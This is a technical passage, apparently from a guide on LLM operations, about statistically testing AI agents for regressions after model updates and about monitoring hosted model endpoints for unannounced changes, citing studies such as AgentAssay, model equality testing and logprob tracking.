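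Chishti and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for hosted models, with written "production contracts", tests grouped by risk and "compatibility gates". Their example gate, for an assistant that writes server code, requires that more than 95% of database tasks pass, that certain mandatory tests pass, that every JSON output has the right format, and that there are no security violations.

A test of the approach ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. The prompts asked for login and password functions, data validation and structured output. Authentication and database query functions stayed stable across models, but output for JSON tasks varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations although the prompt asked for code only. For one prompt with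 missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. A program that expects a fixed format could fail on any of these differences.

The trial shows that a small team can write such tests and find differences with them, but it is weak evidence about how often updates cause regressions. Chishti and colleagues worked by hand in Claude's web interface, ran each prompt only three to five times, and chose their limits by intuition. Some comparisons, such as Haiku with Opus, are between different products rather than successive versions of one. They conclude that tests by category reveal regressions that overall scores miss, but their paper gives no overall scores to compare. Zhang's experiment supports the same conclusion with counts.

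When a gate blocks an update, the owner can keep the old version, change the instructions, or use the new version for everything except refunds. If the owner changes the instructions, the whole suite has to run again because, as Song points out, a sentence added to a long prompt to fix one case often breaks another.

The owner can't pin the payment company's server to a fixed version, so if the suite finds a regression there, the gate can only switch off the refund tool and send refund tickets to staff.

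### Lessons from a disputed study of GPT-4

The best-known measurements of how a model changes over time come from a 2023 study that compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models are long obsolete, but the argument about the results is still useful for designing tests.

In the study's first version, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the March version of GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score.

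*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, describes a second test with 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always called these prime as well, and the June version almost always called them composite. According to the critics, neither version was checking for divisors, and the update had mainly changed which answer the model guessed.

The researchers later revised the test to include both primes and composites, and the score fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If half the numbers were prime, always answering "composite" would score 50%, which is close to the June result. The March score is too high for a model that always answers "prime", so that version must have recognized many of the composites. The critics may have missed this ability because they left out numbers with factors below 30, which are easier to recognize as composite. The revised study still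 shows a decline, though a much smaller one than the first version suggested. The researchers attribute part of it to the June version answering immediately when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

The ticket agent's owner could make the same mistake by testing only tickets that deserve a refund. An update that made the agent refund everyone would then raise the score.

The study also gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June versions of GPT-4. The researchers sent each answer unedited to an online judge, which ran it against tests. The judge accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June answers. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which a chat window would display neatly, but the marks made the program invalid. When the researchers removed everything except the code, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%.

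So the code had improved, but a product that ran the answers unedited would still have broken. The critics objected that the first version of the study had not checked whether the code was correct. An owner needs separate results for correctness and formatting, because a formatting fault may need only a small change to the agent program, while wrong code needs a better model. In the same study, an update helped an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia, which scored 1.2% with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June version. In one example, the March version had found the right answer but gave it in a format the agent program couldn't read, a problem that a test of the model alone would have missed.

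The critics' broader point is that a model's *capability*, what it can do, differs from its *behavior*, what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argued that the study showed changed behavior but gave no evidence of lost capability. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gives a more recent example. It examined whether Claude models keep the small tests that programmers write into a function's documentation. Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them.

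The study is also weaker evidence of silent updates than later papers suggest, because OpenAI offered the March and June models side by side as separate snapshots and the researchers compared them by name. An owner who had pinned the March snapshot would have kept its behavior for as long as OpenAI served it. Chishti and colleagues nevertheless cite the fall from 52% to 10% as a change that happened without a new version.

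The gate should block the update whether the new model can't follow the refund rule or merely doesn't, because the result is the same for the customer with the double charge. The distinction matters when the owner looks for a fix. A clearer instruction may be enough if the model can still follow the rule, but if it has lost the ability, the owner has to stay on the old version or find another model.

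## Deciding whether noisy test results show a regression

In the 200-task comparison, the old model passed 57 of 60 refund tasks and the new one passed 54. The old model might have passed only 54 in another run, so the owner needs a rule for telling a regression from random variation.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an unchanged agent's score can vary. They tested three models on the same 500 programming tasks, with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times. The best and worst scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, though nothing had changed between repetitions. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. An owner who ran a suite once before an update and once after could easily see a three-point drop that the update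 didn't cause.

### How many runs a 10-point drop requires

The owner has to choose three numbers before testing. The *false alarm rate* is the chance that the test reports a regression when the pass rate hasn't changed. *Power* is the chance that it reports a regression when the pass rate has fallen by the *smallest drop worth detecting*, which depends on how serious failures are. For a desk with 1,000 refund tickets a month, a fall from 90% to 80% means 100 more mishandled tickets every month.

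Suppose the ticket agent handles 90% of refund tickets correctly and the owner wants to detect a fall to 80%, with a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 90%. If the owner already knows the old rate exactly, only the new version has to run:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 1.282\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 101$$

Here a run is one attempt at one ticket. The values 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. The square roots measure how much single results vary at each pass rate. The owner would block the update if 16 or more of the 101 runs failed. An agent that still passed 90% would fail at least that many about 4% of the time, and one that passed 80% would do so about 88% of the time. The 4% and 88% differ slightly from the 5% and 90% targets because the formula is an approximation and failures come in whole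 numbers.

If the owner has to measure both versions, each needs about 214 runs:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} \approx 214$$

That makes 428 runs in total, about four times as many. In the first case, the owner compares one noisy number with a fixed one. In the second, both numbers are noisy. The old version may have scored high by chance and the new one low, so the gap between them varies more. Each measurement therefore needs about twice as many runs, and there are two measurements.

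Smaller drops are much more expensive to detect:

| Fall in the pass rate | Runs of the new version, if the owner knows the old rate | Runs of each version, if the owner measures both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 362 | 745 |
| 90% to 80% | 101 | 214 |
| 90% to 70% | 29 | 64 |

Few owners know the old rate exactly. Grading thousands of live tickets gives a close estimate, but only if the test uses the same mix of tickets. An owner whose assumed rate is off by a few points will block good updates or release bad ones.

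### Comparing the versions task by task

The figure of 214 assumes that the two versions handle different tickets, so one version may get harder ones by chance. Giving both versions the same tasks removes that source of noise and lets the owner count the flips that Zhang's release gate is based on. Zhang sets no universal limit on flips, so the owner needs a way to judge whether a given number could be due to chance.

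*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test excludes tasks that both versions pass or both fail, because they give no evidence about which version is better. If the update made no difference overall, each remaining task is as likely to have changed from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

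Suppose that of 200 tasks, 14 flip from pass to fail and 6 from fail to pass. The *p-value* is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the update made no difference:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{14} + \binom{20}{15} + \cdots + \binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = 2 \times \frac{60{,}460}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.12$$

The factor of 2 counts equally uneven splits in the other direction. If the pass rate hadn't changed, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in nine, so the team can't conclude either that the update caused a regression or that it is harmless. The pass rate fell by 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.3-point gain to an 8.3-point loss. This is evidence against a 10-point drop across the suite, but a 5-point drop remains quite possible. If a drop of 5 points would matter, the team should keep the old version and run more tests.

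Kübler and colleagues count only splits in the harmful direction because they want to detect deterioration. Doing the same here would halve the p-value to 0.058. Either a one-sided or a two-sided test is legitimate if the team chooses it before seeing the results.

For the whole suite in the earlier comparison, where the update broke 5 tasks and repaired 15, the same calculation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.04. For refunds, where it broke 4 and repaired 1, the p-value is 0.38. The evidence for better formatting is therefore stronger than the evidence for worse refunds. The owner should still hold the update back, because four broken refund tasks are a good reason to collect more evidence before risking customers' money.

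The number of flipped scores alone is a poor sign of a regression. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. One lower-precision version of the model flipped 8.7% of the scores with no measurable loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points, which the test identified as a real loss. With a larger model and about 20,000 questions, they could detect a loss as small as 0.3 points. A support desk with 200 tasks could not detect a loss that small.

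### Why repeated runs of each task help

If an agent passes a task before an update and fails it afterward, one run each time can't show whether the update caused the failure or the agent was unreliable on that task all along. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent attempted the same repair to the Django web framework twice at temperature zero. The first attempt put the change in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

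Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. *Prediction noise* arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Data noise* arises because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise, but in most of the tests Wang examined, prediction noise was larger than data noise when two models were compared on the same questions.

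HumanEval has 164 programming questions. If two models each answer about half of them correctly, a comparison that ignores the pairing and uses one answer per question needs a gap of 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the results by question reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

For the ticket agent, the owner could run all 200 tasks five times with each version. A duplicate-charge task that goes from five passes to none has almost certainly broken. One that goes from three passes to two probably hasn't, although a single run of each version could have recorded either task as the same flip. The owner then subtracts the new share of passes from the old share for each task and tests the average difference *d̄*:

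$$z = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{200}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the 200 differences. A value above 1.645 indicates a regression at a false alarm rate of 5%. The formula divides by the square root of 200, the number of tickets, rather than 1,000, the number of runs, because five runs of one ticket give little information about other tickets. Treating the 1,000 runs as separate tickets would make the result look more certain than it is.

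Repeating only the 14 tasks that flipped to fail is also a mistake, because some of them failed through bad luck and will pass next time, making the update look better than it is. If money is short, the owner can repeat all 20 flipped tasks with both versions to find out which ones broke, but should use fresh runs of the whole suite to estimate the change in the pass rate.

Repeating a test is most informative when its results vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 tests. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 varied. A reasonable compromise is to run every test once or twice and give the extra runs to those whose results vary.

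Repeated runs also show how consistent the agent is, which an average doesn't show. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. A customer gets one attempt, so an owner may prefer a slightly lower average if fewer tickets depend on luck.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A fixed-length test wastes runs when the answer is obvious early. But if the owner computes an ordinary p-value after every few runs and stops when it falls below 0.05, false alarms become more likely, because each look is another chance for one. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five looks at data with no real effect raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 16.5%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a rate of 37.6% with 100 looks.

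Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) allows a look after every run because it sets its stopping limits with those looks in mind. It keeps a running score of how much better a pass rate of 80% explains the results than a rate of 90% does. For the rates above:

- Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, because a failure is twice as likely at 80%.
- Each pass subtracts 0.118, the size of ln(0.8/0.9), because a pass is slightly less likely at 80%.
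- If the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, the owner blocks the update.
- If it falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, the owner clears it.

Twenty straight passes bring the score to −2.36 and clear the update, while five straight failures bring it to 3.47 and block it. One failure cancels almost six passes, so an update with one early failure needs 25 passes to clear instead of 20. After ten passes and three failures, the score is about 0.9 and testing continues.

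By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with 101 for the fixed test. The average is highest when the true rate is between those values, and is close to 80 runs at 85%. An individual test can take far longer, so the owner should set a maximum number of runs in advance and treat a test that reaches it as undecided.

The tickets must come in random order, because if the suite begins with its 20 easiest tasks, the test could clear an update before the agent handles a difficult refund. The test also assumes the old rate of 90% is known, so an owner who isn't sure of it should measure it first or use a paired comparison.

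### Testing many categories at once

Judging refunds, refusals and other groups separately creates more chances of a false alarm. If an owner runs 20 independent tests at a 5% false alarm rate and the update has changed nothing, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Bhardwaj corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 20 tests at 5% or less. The owner sorts the 20 p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that is above its limit. Suppose the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03. The first is below 0.0025, so it counts as a regression. The second is above 0.0026, so neither it nor any later one counts, even though 0.004 and 0.03 are both below 0.05.

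The correction makes real regressions harder to detect. At the strictest limit, 0.25%, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 418 runs per version instead of 214. An owner with a small budget would do better to name three or four important groups in advance than to test 20 and correct for all of them.

Kübler and colleagues also propose ways to combine groups into one test. Pooling all the flips works best if an update makes the agent slightly worse everywhere, while testing the group with the largest drop relative to its expected noise works best if the damage is limited to one group. The second method is safer for the ticket agent because repaired summaries can't offset broken refunds.

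A single action on the "never allowed" list is enough to block an update, so no p-value is needed. But even a test with hundreds of runs can miss such an action. An agent that sends a refund to a stranger's account in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without doing so. This is another reason for the agent program to reject such refunds itself.

### The evidence for AgentAssay

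Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, an open-source testing tool described in March 2026, combines several of these methods. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate and compares it with the owner's minimum. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In Bhardwaj's example, 45 passes in 50 runs are inconclusive for a minimum of 85%, because the interval extends from 79% to 96%. With 200 runs and the same 90% pass rate, the agent narrowly passes.

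By this rule, the 54 passes in 60 refund tasks are inconclusive for a limit of 95%, because the interval runs from 80% to just over 95%. Even 60 passes in 60 would be inconclusive, since an agent with a perfect record would need 73 runs to show that it meets the limit. An owner who sets a high limit for a small group of tasks therefore has to repeat them or accept a gate that can never give a clear pass. AgentAssay sends inconclusive results to a person.

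Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions returns "fail" only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least as large as the smallest drop worth detecting. If that minimum is 10 points and the true drop is exactly 10 points, chance will make the observed drop smaller than 10 points about half the time. The rule can then return "fail" in at most about half of the checks, so the 90% power derived in the paper can't be right. An owner who uses such a rule should set the required observed drop well below the smallest drop they need to catch.

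AgentAssay also compares *behavioral fingerprints*. It reduces each run to 14 numbers that describe the agent's behavior, including which tools it called, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and whether it recovered from errors. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. This could reveal that the ticket agent had stopped looking up charges before refunding them, even if every test refund was still correct.

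Bhardwaj tested the tool with 7,605 runs on five models, in shopping, customer support and programming scenarios. One experiment compared testing methods on four of the models:

| Method | Runs per check | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs, pass or fail | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential test, pass or fail | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | About 20 | 86% |
| Full system, using recorded runs | 0 new runs | 94% |

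The contrast between 86% and 0% is weaker evidence for fingerprints than it looks, because the experiment contained no deliberate regression. The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so the pass/fail tests correctly reported nothing. The 86% is how often the fingerprint test reported some difference in behavior. Without a known change to compare it with, a reader can't tell how many of those reports were false alarms or how many differences would have mattered to a customer. Bhardwaj says tests with induced regressions are still in preparation.

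The 78% saving has a similar weakness. When every run passes, a sequential test always stops at the same point, so the test took 22 runs every time, which is close to the minimum possible. An agent that passes 90% of its tasks would need more runs, and Bhardwaj's theoretical estimate of the saving in that case is 52%.

Bhardwaj, the paper's only author, tested his own tool, and some of the reported figures conflict. The detection rate for fingerprints is reported as both 86% and 79%, and the rate for the full system as both 94% and 98%. The statistical methods are standard and don't depend on these results, but the claim that fingerprints catch regressions does. Someone else needs to test that claim by introducing regressions on purpose.

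*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) introduced regressions on purpose by damaging prompts for two sets of support tickets. One change reduced the share of answers that followed company policy by 97 percentage points on one set and 93 on the other, and the release gate blocked it. This confirms that the gate catches gross failures, but drops that large would be obvious without statistics. An owner can run a more demanding trial by removing the sentence that requires both charges to settle and checking whether the suite detects the change. The owner can then compare the unchanged agent with itself several times and count the false alarms.

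### Why old recordings can't test a new model

The full system in the table made no new runs because it analyzed recordings of earlier ones. The owner can check recordings against a new rule or use them to find out which tools the tests never use. But they contain only what the old version did. A new model may look up a different customer at the second step, and the recording would contain neither the result of that call nor the model's response to it.

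Bhardwaj accepts this and concludes that detecting a regression generally requires new runs of the new version. The 100% saving therefore can't apply to the main question about the ticket agent, which is whether the new model handles refunds worse than the old one.

The owner can still use recorded results for the old version, which halves the number of new runs. The owner should first repeat a sample of the recorded runs, though. If the payment company has changed its refund tool since the recording, a difference between the two versions may have nothing to do with the model.

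### What a full check costs and how to pay less

Bhardwaj estimates that a full regression check costs $25,000 to $75,000, assuming 50 scenarios, 100 runs of each and $5 to $15 per run. Even that may be too few runs, because 100 runs of each version give only about a 64% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%.

Bhardwaj's price range per run is high for most agents. In Bhardwaj's experiments, even the most expensive model averaged about a third of a cent per run, though the tasks were very short. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected measured costs for three leading models in June 2026. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, cost $715 to $935, or less than $2 a task. Long tasks can reach Bhardwaj's range. On Commit0, which has only 54 tasks, the most expensive model cost more than $12 a task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts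 the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800.

In another example, Bhardwaj assumes 15 cents per run for a customer support agent. At that price, the 428 runs above cost $64, and running 200 tasks five times each on both versions costs $300. Most support desks could afford that for each model update, but not for every prompt edit. For small edits, the sequential test on refund tasks would usually cost less than $15.

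Agents with longer tasks need other ways to reduce testing costs, such as running fewer tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways to select tasks across ten benchmarks. The best way to estimate a success rate was usually to group tasks by characteristics such as type and length, then take some from each group. For one agent on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 tasks instead of 500 reduced the cost from $225 to $47 and changed the estimated success rate by 0.8 percentage points.

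An owner who wants failures to investigate needs a different selection of tasks. When another language model picked the tasks it judged hardest, the agent failed 53.0% of them, compared with 27.4% of a random selection. The 53.0% overstates the agent's failure rate on the whole suite, so the owner shouldn't compare it with a limit meant for that rate.

Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping tasks whose results are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and removed the 5,604 whose result never changed. When they tested two lower-precision versions of the model, more than 85% of the flips were on the remaining questions. This method suits small changes to the same model, but a new model can fail tasks that the old one always passed, so the ticket agent's owner should keep the stable tasks and run each of them once.

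Testers can also save steps by stopping a run when its outcome looks certain. Shi and colleagues trained a predictor on thousands of earlier runs by other agents. It eliminated 13% to 26% of steps on three benchmarks and predicted outcomes with 89% to 97% accuracy. A support desk is unlikely to have that many graded runs from different agents. Stopping early is also risky for refunds, because an agent can look up the right customer, find both charges and then send the money to the wrong account in its last step.

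## Watching a live model endpoint for unannounced changes

The owner runs the tests in the last two sections after learning about an update. But a provider can change the software behind a pinned snapshot without announcing it, so the owner wouldn't know to test. To catch such changes, the owner can frequently send the model endpoint a few fixed prompts and check whether it still answers them as it did before. This check doesn't show whether the ticket agent still handles refunds correctly.

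Running the full regression test all the time would cost too much. At 15 cents a run, one pass through 200 tasks costs $30, which comes to about $11,000 a year if the owner runs it daily and $263,000 if hourly. Even simple benchmarks can be too expensive to keep running. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmark scores can also miss changes because, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing*, benchmarks usually record only a model's most likely answer, while many users sample from the full range of possible answers.

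### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

Since an unchanged model can answer the same prompt in different ways, the owner has to compare how often each answer occurs. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the endpoint gave answer *y* to prompt *x* when the owner recorded a baseline, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the probability now. If nothing has changed, then for every test prompt and every answer

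$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

The owner sees only samples of answers from each period, not these probabilities. A *two-sample test* computes a p-value from the difference between the samples. As in a regression test, a large p-value doesn't prove that nothing has changed, because the samples may have been too small or the prompts badly chosen.

### Comparing sampled texts

Gao and colleagues call this problem *model equality testing*. Their method needs only the text of the answers:

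1. Choose about 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages.
2. Collect about ten answers to each, up to 50 tokens long, at a temperature of 1. Store them as the baseline.
3. Later, collect the same number again.
4. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
5. Calculate the average agreement within the old answers, within the new ones and between the two sets, and combine them:

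$$D = A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{new}} - 2A_{\text{between}}$$

6. Mix all the answers to each prompt, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate *D* again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions with a *D* at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two old answers agree at 60% of positions on average and two new ones at 64%, but an old and a new one agree at only 50%. Then *D* is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.24. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about the same and *D* would be close to zero.

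In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with lower numerical precision or an added watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint's output with that of Meta's published weights, which they ran themselves, and accepted an endpoint if it matched at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 did not match, and each test cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every model and set of prompts tested. The output of its Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the team reports that no provider saw the results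 before publication.

The audit shows that hosts' models differed from the published weights, but not when any of them changed. The ticket agent's owner can't get the weights of a closed model, so they have to use the endpoint's earlier answers as the baseline. If the endpoint was already serving a cheaper substitute on the first day, later tests wouldn't detect the substitution.

### Comparing log probabilities

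A response's text shows only which tokens the model sampled. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. Chauvin and colleagues use these for *logprob tracking*. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the list of log probabilities, repeating this several times in each period. If a token is missing from one list, they give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

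The test statistic is the average change over all *n* tokens seen:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{ old}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{ new}}\right|$$

Here *ā* is a token's average log probability in one period. An invented example has three requests in each period and two tokens:

| | "Hello" | "The" |
|---|---|---|
| Old requests | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51 | −1.60, −1.58, −1.62 |
| Old average | −0.51 | −1.60 |
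| New requests | −0.61, −0.60, −0.62 | −1.45, −1.47, −1.43 |
| New average | −0.61 | −1.45 |
| Change | 0.10 | 0.15 |

*S* is the average of 0.10 and 0.15, or 0.125. To get a p-value, the owner again mixes the requests and divides them into two groups. Six requests can form two groups of three in 20 ways. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give 0.125, because every other division mixes old and new requests, which brings the averages closer together. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, and three requests per period can never give a lower one. With ten per period there are 184,756 divisions, so a shift this clear would have a p-value of about 0.00001. In practice, the software tries only a random selection of the divisions.

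In the example, the probability of "Hello" fell from about 60% to 54%. Someone counting how often "Hello" appeared in the text would need more than 1,000 answers from each period to detect that fall reliably, according to the formula in the last section. Log probabilities reveal it in a few requests because they vary so little between requests.

### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

Many endpoints return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets similar sensitivity from text by using *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

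The method depends on a low temperature. For two leading tokens whose scores differ by *δ*, the temperature formula from the first section gives the leader a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

Suppose a tiny update moves the two scores apart or together by 0.01. The effect on *p* depends on whether the tokens were tied:

| Temperature | Tied before the update | 2 points apart before the update |
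|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% becomes 50.25% | 88.1% becomes 88.0% |
| 0.1 | 50% becomes 52.5% | Stays at 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% becomes 73.1% | Stays at 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% becomes 99.995% | Stays at 100% |

At a temperature of 1, neither prompt helps much in detecting the update. At 0.001, the update changes one prompt's output from a roughly even split between two answers to almost always the same answer, so a few answers are enough to detect it. The other prompt gives the same answer before and after the update.

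One answer carries *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*² of information about a small change in *δ*. When two tokens tie, *p*(1 − *p*) is one quarter at any temperature, so dividing the temperature by ten multiplies the information by 100. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than *T*² as the temperature falls, so the information approaches zero. The paper proves a version of this result for any number of tied tokens.

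Exact ties should almost never occur, since scores can take so many values. In practice, the researchers found plenty, which they attribute to rounding and to the small variations between runs on a busy server. They find the prompts by trial and error:

1. Send a very short prompt three times at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows.
2. If all three answers start with the same token, discard the prompt. If they differ, keep it.
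3. Continue until there are five such prompts.
4. Send each of the five 50 times and store the answers as the baseline.

A prompt with an even tie between two answers has a one-quarter chance of giving the same answer three times in a row, so trying each prompt three times finds three quarters of the ties. Trying each prompt twice finds only half but takes fewer requests per prompt. If one prompt in 100 has a tie, the search takes an average of 400 requests per find with two tries, 399 with three and 456 with four, so three is the best choice, though barely better than two.

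For each later check, the researchers send each of the five prompts three times. They measure how far the new token shares are from the old ones using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, and average it over the five prompts. For an unchanged prompt with an even tie, the expected distance is 0.25. It rises to 0.5 if the model always gives one of the two old answers, and to 1 if it gives only answers absent from the baseline. The researchers don't use the simpler rule of flagging any baseline token that is missing from the new answers, although in theory a missing token indicates a change. With only three new answers per prompt, five unchanged prompts with even ties would cause a false alarm 76% of the time.

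The researchers searched 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them with 1,000 prompts, and on 76% with 2,000. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days, and flagged eight. They flagged an endpoint if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. One of the eight matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with a different name and twice the size. The other seven have no direct confirmation, although two may relate to a similar redirection.

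### Accuracy, cost and access

Chauvin's team built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare methods on changes of known size. It makes 58 slightly altered versions of an open model. Some are trained further for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step, and others have some weights removed or random noise added to their weights. The first study used five models with up to 8 billion weights each, giving 290 altered versions.

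The score is the *area under the ROC curve*. It equals the probability that a test gives a higher value when it compares the original model with an altered one than when it compares the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Method | What the endpoint must provide | Score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
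| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border-input tracking | Text and a low temperature | About 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The last row's score isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from the later study, which used nine models and a wider range of changes. The costs aren't strictly comparable either. Judging by the token counts, the $0.14 for the log-probability method covers one request an hour, so a new set of ten takes ten hours to collect, whereas the $2.20 for the border-input method covers a full check of 15 requests every hour. Ten log-probability requests an hour would cost about $1.40, so the two methods are closer in price than they appear in the table. Both are far cheaper than the other two.

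The table is also somewhat unfair to model equality testing. In the later study, the same test scored 0.88 when the researchers ran it at temperature zero, and it cost $67 a year. Methods score well on TinyChange by detecting tiny changes, many of which no customer would notice. When the researchers deleted weights, logprob tracking reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, while model equality testing did so only when half were gone. An owner who mainly fears a swapped model doesn't need the greater sensitivity. The researchers who built the benchmark also invented the two methods that do best on it, though they have published their code.

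Access to log probabilities is the bigger obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues reached 710 endpoints through the gateway OpenRouter, and 164 of them (23%) returned log probabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and all the xAI models available there. Providers can also change the terms of access. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own endpoint. That would raise the yearly cost of one request an hour from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still very little, but the monitoring would end if a provider stopped returning log probabilities.

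Border-input tracking requires a low temperature, and some of the newest models don't let customers set the temperature. It also requires access to the first token the model generates, so it couldn't work on two Amazon endpoints where the model reasoned before answering and the host hid the reasoning.

For such models, the method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) looks more practical. It uses five prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models have strong preferences in such choices, even when told to choose at random, and these preferences differ from model to model. The researchers stored 1,000 answers to each prompt as a baseline and compared them with 50 new ones. They ran a chi-squared test for each prompt, then combined the five p-values. The combination gives most weight to the smallest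 p-values, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones.

A check takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The highest price is for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which would cost about $18 a year to check daily. For each of four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was correct in more than 99.5% of trials, averaged over the genuine model and 15 substitutes. But each substitution replaced the whole model, so the results don't show that the method would detect a small retraining or a slight loss of precision.

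### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

The largest field study of unannounced changes used logprob tracking. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses.

Frequent checks need a strict alarm rule, because an hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise 438 false alarms a year on a single unchanged endpoint. The researchers compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them and flagged a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average and also above 1.0. The first condition was meant to prevent constant alarms from naturally unsteady endpoints. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical listed token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely.

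The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
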